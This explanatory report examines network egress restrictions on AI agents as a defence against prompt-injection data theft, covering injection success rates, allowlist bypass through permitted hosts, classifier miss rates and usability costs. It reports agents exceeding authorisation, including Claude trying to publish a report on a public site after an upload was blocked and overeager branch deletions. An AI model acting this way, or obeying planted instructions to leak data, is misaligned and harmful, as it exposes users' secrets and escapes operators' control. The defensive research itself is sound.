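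OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that works inside the user's own browser, with the same context and data. Users want this access, but it means a successful attack could expose their data. An operator can avoid this by giving the web agent a fresh browser on a separate machine, with no logins, saved passwords or company files. The agent can then visit any site, and an attacker who hijacked it would find little to steal. A second agent, with no web access, can work with the private records.

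Suppose a company wants to replace a supplier. The web agent collects the names, prices and delivery times of possible replacements, and the second agent compares them with the company's confidential contracts. An instruction planted on a web page could reach the second agent through the web agent's report and distort the comparison, but the second agent would have no direct way to send the contracts out. Restricting the report to a few fixed fields, such as a numeric price, would leave less room for instructions.

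Data should flow only from the web agent to the second agent. If the second agent can send follow-up questions back, it can include contract details in them, and the web agent may pass those details to a site. A person can write the questions instead, but this is slower. Separation is impractical when a task requires both private data and live interaction on the same website, such as booking a trip through the user's own account. For those tasks, Anthropic recommends a dedicated account with few privileges and human confirmation of any changes to it.

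## How much egress restrictions reduce data theft

An attacker who plants an instruction can steal data only if the agent follows the instruction and the network allows the data out. Training and screening make the agent less likely to follow the instruction, while egress restrictions limit where the agent can send data. Developers have published many measurements of how often agents follow planted instructions, but very few experiments have varied the network policy.

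### The Silent Egress experiment

The most direct comparison comes from *Silent Egress*, a February 2026 experiment by researchers at eBay. They used qwen2.5:7b, a model small enough to run on their own machines. In each run, a user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The agent's software automatically fetched the page, which contained planted instructions for the model to send secrets to the attacker. The researchers counted a leak when a request reached the attacker's server, regardless of what the model answered.

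The main experiment had 480 runs, 30 for each of 16 versions of the attack. The versions differed in where the instruction appeared in the page, whether a redirect led to the page, and whether the model had to send the secret whole or in four pieces. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user gave no sign of the theft. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server, so the planted text almost certainly caused the leaks.

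The researchers then took one simple version of the attack and tested eight defences against it, with 30 runs for each defence and 30 with none:

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Leak probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.000 |
| System prompt that forbids following web content | 66.7% | 0.667 |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 1.000 |
| Both the prompt and the tags | 56.7% | 0.567 |
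| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses and redirects | 83.3% | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0 |
| All of the above | 0% | 0 |

With the allowlist in place, the model still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but the filter refused every request. A log of those refusals would also have alerted the operator to an attack that the user couldn't see.

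The zero result is weak evidence because the researchers chose an attacker's domain outside the four-domain list, and any working filter refuses an unlisted domain. If the attacker had used a permitted host, as in the Cowork leak, the same filter would have let the request through. The researchers acknowledge that attackers can use compromised legitimate sites or redirects on trusted ones, but they didn't test either method or leaks through DNS.

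Some of the other zeros are harder to explain. With no defence, the model tried to send the secret in every run. With the word filter, it apparently tried in only 23.3% of runs, even though the filter acts after the model has decided what to send. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the secret in a form the filter didn't recognise, but then some of those requests should have reached the attacker. The figures for split secrets must also be wrong, because the reported chance of a leak within the first three requests (16%) is lower than the chance for the first request alone (26%), which the researchers' own definition makes impossible.

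The setup also favoured the attacker. The secrets were in the text the model was reading, so it didn't have to search for them, and the basic system prompt contained no warning. A stronger model with better instructions might have leaked less often even without a network defence. These conditions don't weaken the allowlist result, because the filter applies the same rules whichever model is used.

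### When the user delivers the attack

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, also from February 2026, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The attack came through the user, so a model-level defence had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

Anthropic doesn't report repeating the exercise with egress controls turned on, so its conclusion that they would have blocked the upload is an inference. That inference is safe if the sandbox refuses unlisted hosts. But if the sandbox asks the user instead, an employee who had just agreed to run the prompt might well have approved the host too, especially since users approve most permission requests.

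### How often attacks get past the model

Most published tests use instructions hidden in the content an agent reads, and newer models resist these much better than qwen2.5:7b did. In one test that Anthropic cites, run by the security company Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.7 followed about 0.1% of single attacks, and 5–6% of attackers succeeded within 100 attempts when they could revise the attack after each failure. According to The Decoder, the older Claude Opus 4.5 followed 4.7% of single attacks in a Gray Swan test, and attackers succeeded 63% of the time within 100 attempts.

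Anthropic published more detailed figures on 1 September 2026 in the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1. They come from a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked well against several models:

| Model | Success after 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
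| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. For Fable 5.1, the risk was concentrated in agents that control a desktop, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding.

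These figures can change for a given model. In July, Opus 5 scored 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15, according to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). By September, its rates on the benchmark had roughly doubled. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results and changed the test so that some requests went to an older model.

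An attacker who adapts to the exact task succeeds far more often. For its coding test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Without the additional detectors that Anthropic uses in many of its products, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With the detectors on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, across 18 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know the deployment in such detail and risk detection each time they try.

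OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly through chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in emails, web pages and other content. The low figure for direct attacks doesn't contradict the phishing exercise, because OpenAI's direct attacks came from an automated attacker, not from a user tricked into making a plausible request.

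The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. This result doesn't rule out a small failure rate. If the true rate were 2%, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still find no failures about 7% of the time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Anthropic released another model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November.

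### Combining a successful attack with an open path

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt makes the agent follow the attacker's instruction. If *n* attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (*p*), the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can easily make 1,000 attempts. Anthropic's example of prompt injection is a single email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can affect every agent that summarises it.

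The agent's obedience alone doesn't deliver the data. Let *q* be the chance that the network policy leaves a path the attacker can use. If every attempt meets the same policy, the chance of a loss is

*q* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ].

If the path is open or closed independently for each attempt, perhaps because different users have approved different hosts, the chance is 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. The table shows both cases for *p* = 0.1%. The values of *q* are illustrative because nobody has measured *q*.

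| Chance of an open path | Same policy, 1,000 attempts | Varying policy, 1,000 attempts | Same policy, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.2% | 63.2% | More than 99.9% |
| 50% | 31.6% | 39.4% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to get past the model, but they don't open a path that the network policy blocks. If better training halves *p*, the chance that a single attempt gets past the model, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to 39% when every path is open. With 10,000 attempts, it is still above 99%. Halving the chance that a path is open halves the risk regardless of the number of attempts, as long as the policy stays the same.

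However, the vendors of several cloud agents publish their preset lists, so an attacker can look for a usable host before writing the instruction instead of relying on luck. For an attacker who knows the list, *q* is close to 1 if the list contains such a host, and 0 if it doesn't and every other route is closed. A *q* of 10% is better understood as an operator's uncertainty about their own list. Across many companies with that uncertainty, about one in ten would have an open path and face the full 63% risk, while the rest would face no risk from this kind of theft.

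The value of *q* also depends on the size of the data. A path that can carry a key may be too narrow for a repository, so the same policy can have a very different *q* for each.

In the phishing exercise, *p* is close to 1, so the risk depends almost entirely on the network policy and on which files the agent can read.

### Where independence fails

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result has no bearing on the next. The published tests allow a rough check, by comparing the success rate after many attempts with the rate the formula predicts:

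| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 5–6% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with detectors | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% (18 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, coding, with detectors | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 28% (11 of 40 scenarios) |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row because successful attempts are concentrated in certain scenarios. In the coding test with detectors on, about 164 of the 8,000 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, all in 18 of the 40 scenarios. In each of the other 22, all 200 attempts failed. An operator whose agent does a task like one of those 18 scenarios faces much more risk than average, while other operators may face almost none.

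If the same model reads the same email in all thousand inboxes, it may follow the instruction in many of them or in none. At an average success rate of 0.1%, the expected number of successes is still one. But clustering makes it more likely that every attempt fails, and if any succeed, many people are likely to lose data at once. Similarly, one unsafe host in a preset allowlist exposes every customer who uses the list.

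An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can raise *p* over repeated attempts, so a rate measured with fixed attacks may be too low. The 63% figure is therefore not a forecast or a reliable upper limit.

*p* and *q* can also affect each other. To get past an allowlist, the attacker may need a more complicated instruction, such as one that uses a particular function of a permitted service. In *Silent Egress*, the attack succeeded in 99% of runs when the model had to send the secret whole and in 77% when it had to send it in pieces. Complexity may give some protection, though probably less with a more capable model. But a request to a familiar service may look more legitimate to the model than a request to an unknown server, which would raise *p*.

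The injection rates also cover more than theft. Gray Swan's benchmark includes destroyed data, compromised systems and unwanted payments as well as stolen data. An egress restriction may not stop an agent from deleting files, so multiplying the benchmark's overall rate by *q* gives only a rough estimate of theft.

### Other studies of network policy

*Silent Egress* compares an open network with one short allowlist, and other recent studies add only partial evidence. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an attack built into the model and argues that data can leave through name lookups as long as the sandbox's DNS is connected to the internet.

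*Permission Denied* (2026) used a more realistic policy, restricting its coding agents to a fixed list of 205 domains adapted from the default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions. Before each agent started, automated checks tried to bypass the proxy, such as by connecting directly to an IP address or starting another process. These checks can show that the proxy blocks unlisted destinations, but the study evaluated coding under restrictions, not data theft. The same setup would suit a test of leaks through allowed domains, since a list that long probably includes several that accept uploads.

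*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studied models with a hidden tendency to leak data through their tools. Filters on the content the agent retrieved didn't stop the leaks, because the stolen data travelled in requests that looked relevant to the user's task. The study recommends, but didn't test, combining allowlists with limits on how much data each tool can send and how random its URLs may look.

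None of these studies measured theft in real deployments or compared an open network, a broad preset and a short allowlist against an attacker who knew which hosts were allowed and could use any of them. PromptArmor's Cowork demonstration showed that an attacker could steal data through a permitted host, but it didn't measure how often the attack would succeed.

A useful experiment would give the same agent the same tasks under each egress policy and let attackers study the allowlist before writing their instructions. It would count the data that reached accounts the attackers controlled, as well as requests to unlisted servers, and would report short secrets and large files separately. Researchers could run it with invented data and test accounts.

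Theft rates from real use would be harder to get. Companies would have to report how many agent sessions they ran under each policy and how many thefts they found, and they may miss some. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

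## What tight restrictions cost in usefulness

Closing the network doesn't make an agent less useful on tasks that never use it. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave an open-weight model simple repository tasks in a sandbox with no network. The agent completed 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. All 14 failures came from tasks that required an upload to an approved service. The success rates depend on how many upload tasks the researchers wrote, so they aren't an estimate of how much usefulness a typical developer would lose.

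### What stops working

Package installation is usually the first thing to break. In Claude Code's cloud, as of November 2026, a setup script that fails because the network level is None can prevent the session from starting. Installation can fail even when the right host is allowed. According to Anthropic, the JavaScript tool Bun has known problems fetching packages through the company's proxy.

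Private registries are harder to use. Claude Code's preset list doesn't include a company's own registry, so someone has to add it. If the registry needs a key, the user can store it as a network secret, but only if the registry accepts connections from the internet. The setup script can't use that secret, so Claude has to install the private packages again in every session. Putting the key in the setup script would avoid the repeated installs, but anyone who uses the environment can read the script.

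Tests that call live services fail unless the operator has allowed each service, and a test that uses an ordinary database driver fails in Claude Code's local sandbox even when its database is allowed. Some failures look like network problems but have other causes. For example, the test runner jest can hang in that sandbox because it uses watchman, a file-watching program that doesn't work there. Adding domains doesn't help, but running jest without watchman fixes it. Git over SSH works on Linux once the host is allowed but fails on macOS, as Anthropic noted in October 2026, so the same allowlist can give different results on the two systems.

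An agent in a tightly restricted sandbox can often still look up documentation, because the web tools in Claude Code and Codex don't depend on the sandbox's network access. If an administrator turns those tools off too, the agent has to rely on what it learned in training, which may describe an older version of the library it's using.

A proxy can also block particular operations on an allowed service. In Claude Code's cloud, the commands `gh pr` and `gh issue`, which manage pull requests and issues on GitHub, fail because they rely on GraphQL. The proxy returns a 403 (forbidden) error with a message pointing to GitHub's REST API instead. Claude also has built-in tools that read issues, list pull requests and post comments, so the restriction usually causes only one failed attempt. But some GitHub features, such as its current Projects boards, are available only through GraphQL, so Claude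 can't use them through the proxy.

### How much task success falls

*Permission Denied* comes closest to a paired test for coding. It ran 12 models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with and without security restrictions. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

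That policy combined a domain allowlist with limits on files and privileges, so the totals overstate the cost of the network limit. The study also tested an intermediate policy that removed only root access, meaning administrator rights inside the sandbox. It gives separate results for two models, each in two agent programs:

| Model and program | Open | No root access | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
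| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build | 34.5% | 27.3% | 25.5% |
| Grok 4.5 in Codex | 76.8% | 65.5% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

Most of the drop in success came from removing root access. Adding the allowlist, the file limits and the remaining privilege limits lowered success by at most 2.7 points, and in one case success rose slightly. This suggests that the allowlist caused these agents to fail few extra tasks, although it may have made the tasks more expensive to run. With these restrictions added, the cost of running the 89 tasks rose by another 51% for Grok 4.5 in Grok Build and by 8% for Luna in Codex.

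I would not stretch this result very far.

The allowlist had 205 domains, so a shorter list or a closed network could reduce usefulness more. The researchers ran each task only three times, and the restrictions may have partly masked one another's effects.

Comparisons with an open network on public benchmarks can also be misleading, because the answers are often online. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports a test by Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor limited the network to package registries and removed the repository's history, where an agent can also find the fix. One model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software bugs, fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Much of that drop may come from agents no longer copying the published fix, and a company wouldn't see that loss on its own unsolved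 bugs. Private repositories with unpublished fixes would give a fairer test.

None of these studies covers computer use. The evidence of lost usefulness in desktop and browser agents comes from individual cases, such as the features that ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode turns off, not measurements. For coding agents, the share of the loss caused by network restrictions is still only a rough inference.

### How agents and users respond to a refusal

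An agent that doesn't understand why a command failed can waste a lot of time on it. Haugland (2026) reports in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor's agents kept retrying blocked commands without requesting more access. Cursor then changed the command output to name the restriction responsible, and the agents recovered much better. The agents in *Permission Denied* saw only ordinary error messages. In most of their additional failures, they ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, so the user paid for the whole attempt.

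An agent that can't send data one way may also try another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A second model blocked the attempt.

Users typically start by adding domains to the allowlist. OpenAI tells users of Codex cloud that finding the right ones "might take some trial and error". Copilot makes this easier by listing the blocked address and the command that requested it on the pull request, although the developer may see the warning only after the agent has finished without the file it needed. GitHub administrators can then add the host or turn off the firewall. Turning it off is quicker, particularly when a build needs several hosts and each attempt reveals only one.

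Users can also abandon tight restrictions less obviously, by adding a broad wildcard to the allowlist. In Codex, a bare `*` allows every public host that no other rule denies, and OpenAI advises users to treat it as broad network access.

The vendors haven't published figures on how often users add domains, choose wildcards or disable a network restriction. The closest data are about permission prompts in general. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those are shares of all users or only of users with such rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where Claude Code's domain list blocks almost nothing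 unless someone has locked it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff, a "sizable minority" of whom allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside Codex's sandbox. Because the sandbox enforces the network limit, such a rule removes that limit too. These cases show that many users will give up protection for fewer interruptions, but not that network restrictions caused the behaviour.

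### Fewer prompts inside a firm boundary

A sandbox can also save users time. If the operating system prevents a command from contacting unknown hosts or changing files outside the sandbox, the agent can run it without asking. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code.

Anthropic has also reported that users approve about 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. These are all the company's own figures, and it hasn't published the data behind them. The 84% figure comes from its own employees, whose projects and habits may differ from those of its customers.

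A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are harmless. An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and, during each session, replace the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that unnecessary prompts make later ones less useful.

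Cursor's agents stop 40% less often with the sandbox than without it, according to Haugland, and when they ask for approval, it is most often for internet access. The 40% figure is also self-reported, and it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 84% because the products prompt for different things. Haugland doesn't say whether Cursor assigned users to the two groups at random. In February 2026, a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, in the announcement for Cursor 2.0, says the company chose a sandbox without network access over a very detailed allowlist to reduce the number of interactions per task.

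In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Many such actions are routine network calls, so the choice of allowed domains largely determines how often the user is interrupted. An empty list leads to constant approval requests. Adding domains reduces them, but a very broad list provides little protection.

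### Letting a second model approve

Approval by a classifier, as in Claude Code's auto mode, interrupts people less than manual approval, but unlike a fixed rule, it sometimes makes mistakes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations or the content the agent has retrieved, so neither can influence it directly. The first stage is a quick filter that leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

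The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but increases misses. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full system blocked 0.4%. But the share of overeager actions missed rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with the full system. In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but exceeds what the user authorised, such as by deleting remote branches after a vague request to tidy up.

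At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 250 actions would have one wrongful block on average. This usually does little harm, because Claude is told the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%, because it comes from only 52 actions. If those were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

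Newer tests use different sets of actions, so the results below don't form a trend:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| OpenAI, synthetic overeager actions, April 2026 | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, synthetic prompt injections, April 2026 | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, commands from the tester experiment, August 2026 | 11% |
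| Anthropic with Apollo Research, synthetic attacks, August 2026 | 7%, down from 12% |

Anthropic's August announcement doesn't update the 0.4% and 17% figures. By then, the company considered the classifier good enough to make auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a block, but that figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from false alarms.

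OpenAI's reviewer refused 7 of the 720 actions that left the sandbox. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Trębacz and colleagues base their figure of roughly 200 times fewer interruptions than in manual mode on these counts.

The independent preprint *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that auto mode missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported, particularly because it doesn't review some file edits. The tasks were chosen to be difficult, so the result isn't an average for everyday work, but the gap is real because Claude Code lets the agent edit project files without consulting the classifier.

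A classifier works best alongside an allowlist. A strict list blocks every unlisted host, whereas Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out. But the classifier can sometimes catch an upload to an allowed host. As of August 2026, it also checked whether the destination of a `git push` was public or private, which a list of hostnames can't do.

### Ways to recover lost function

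An operator can often restore what an agent needs without opening the network to it. The main options differ in who has to maintain them and what risk they leave:

| Remedy | What it restores | Upkeep | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebuilt image | Known tools and packages | Rebuilding after dependency changes and security fixes | A malicious package in the image reaches every session |
| Internal package mirror | Packages nobody planned for | Running and patching a server | Malicious packages, or an intruder who takes over the mirror |
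| Cached documentation | Information about libraries | Keeping copies in step with the versions in use | Outdated advice and planted instructions |
| Per-task domain list | Live services for the tasks that need them | Writing and reviewing many lists | Every function of each listed host |

A prebuilt image is the best starting point because it adds no live connection to the agent's session. Claude Code's cloud can produce something similar automatically by running the setup script once, saving the resulting files and reusing them for about seven days. If setup takes longer than roughly five minutes, it saves nothing and each new session must repeat the setup. Changing the allowed hosts also triggers a rebuild, so tuning the list by trial and error slows down new sessions.

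If an agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs a library missing from its image, a package mirror can supply it. The sandboxes in *Arctic-SWE* have no direct route to the internet and can reach only the training system and a package proxy that requires authentication. Running a mirror may be more work for a small team than allowing two public package hosts. In a company with hundreds of agents, a mirror also lets security staff block a bad package in one place.

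Caching works well for reference material that changes slowly. OpenAI (2026) reports that its own developers' copies of Codex can search only OpenAI's cache of the web. A team can also include the manuals for its main libraries in the sandbox image.

Per-task lists are the most precise option, but they take the most work. In the test system described by *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), each task declares its own domains, but the proxy can't inspect what the agent does at those domains. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes rules that also cover paths and methods, but the system's designers still had to study individual tasks. For some Go programming exercises, the public package service offered later versions of the repository the agent was supposed to fix, so the designers blocked that repository and its copies before allowing the rest of the service.

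Restoring uploads is harder than restoring downloads. When Singh and Srinivasa let a program outside the sandbox deliver approved uploads, all the harmless tasks worked again, but secrets also leaked. In a separate small experiment, they required each report to match an exact format, which stopped both attacks but rejected both harmless reports because their formatting differed slightly. After the check was adjusted to ignore those differences, it accepted the harmless reports and still stopped the attacks. A company with many kinds of report would need to repeat that work for each kind.

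### Building a list from blocked requests

Operators can adjust network restrictions more accurately by logging refused connections than by guessing. OpenAI records what Codex's network proxy allows and denies, and uses those records to see how often the sandbox blocks or prompts and where its settings need adjustment.

Suppose a team gives its agent access to `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, then collects the refused requests from 20 sessions on a web application. The hosts and numbers here are invented, apart from npm's real registry:

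| Refused host | Requests | Sessions | Cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | 412 | 18 | Installing JavaScript packages | Allow downloads only |
| `stats.example.org` | 230 | 20 | A build tool reporting its usage | Keep blocked and turn off reporting |
| `api.payments.example` | 140 | 12 | Tests calling a live payment service | Keep blocked and use a simulated service |
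| `packages.example.com` | 64 | 16 | Installing the company's own packages | Allow downloads, with a read-only key added by the proxy |
| `docs.example.org` | 11 | 5 | Reading a library's manual | Put a copy in the image |
| `browsers.example.net` | 9 | 9 | Downloading a browser for tests | Put the browser in the image |
| `collector.example.net` | 1 | 1 | A command copied from a stranger's issue | Keep blocked and investigate |

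The team adds only two of the seven hosts to the list, although those two account for 476 of the 867 refused requests. The number of requests is a poor basis for the decision, because allowing every host with more than 100 would let through the payment service and the usage tracker but still block the team's own package registry. The team also needs to know which command made each request and why, since an attacker can choose a hostname that looks like an ordinary dependency.

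One round of allowlist changes is rarely enough. A program that can't reach its first host never requests the second, so new blocked hosts appear after each change. For example, a JavaScript package might install and then try to download a compiled component from another host. The team has to keep rerunning the builds and tests until the only requests still blocked are ones it intends to block.

A proxy in audit mode records violations but lets the requests through, so one run can reveal most of the hosts a build needs. This mode leaves the network open, so the team should use it only with trusted input, test credentials and code that isn't confidential. Once the allowlist is in force, the team can compare it with the log of permitted requests every few months and remove the hosts that no build has used.
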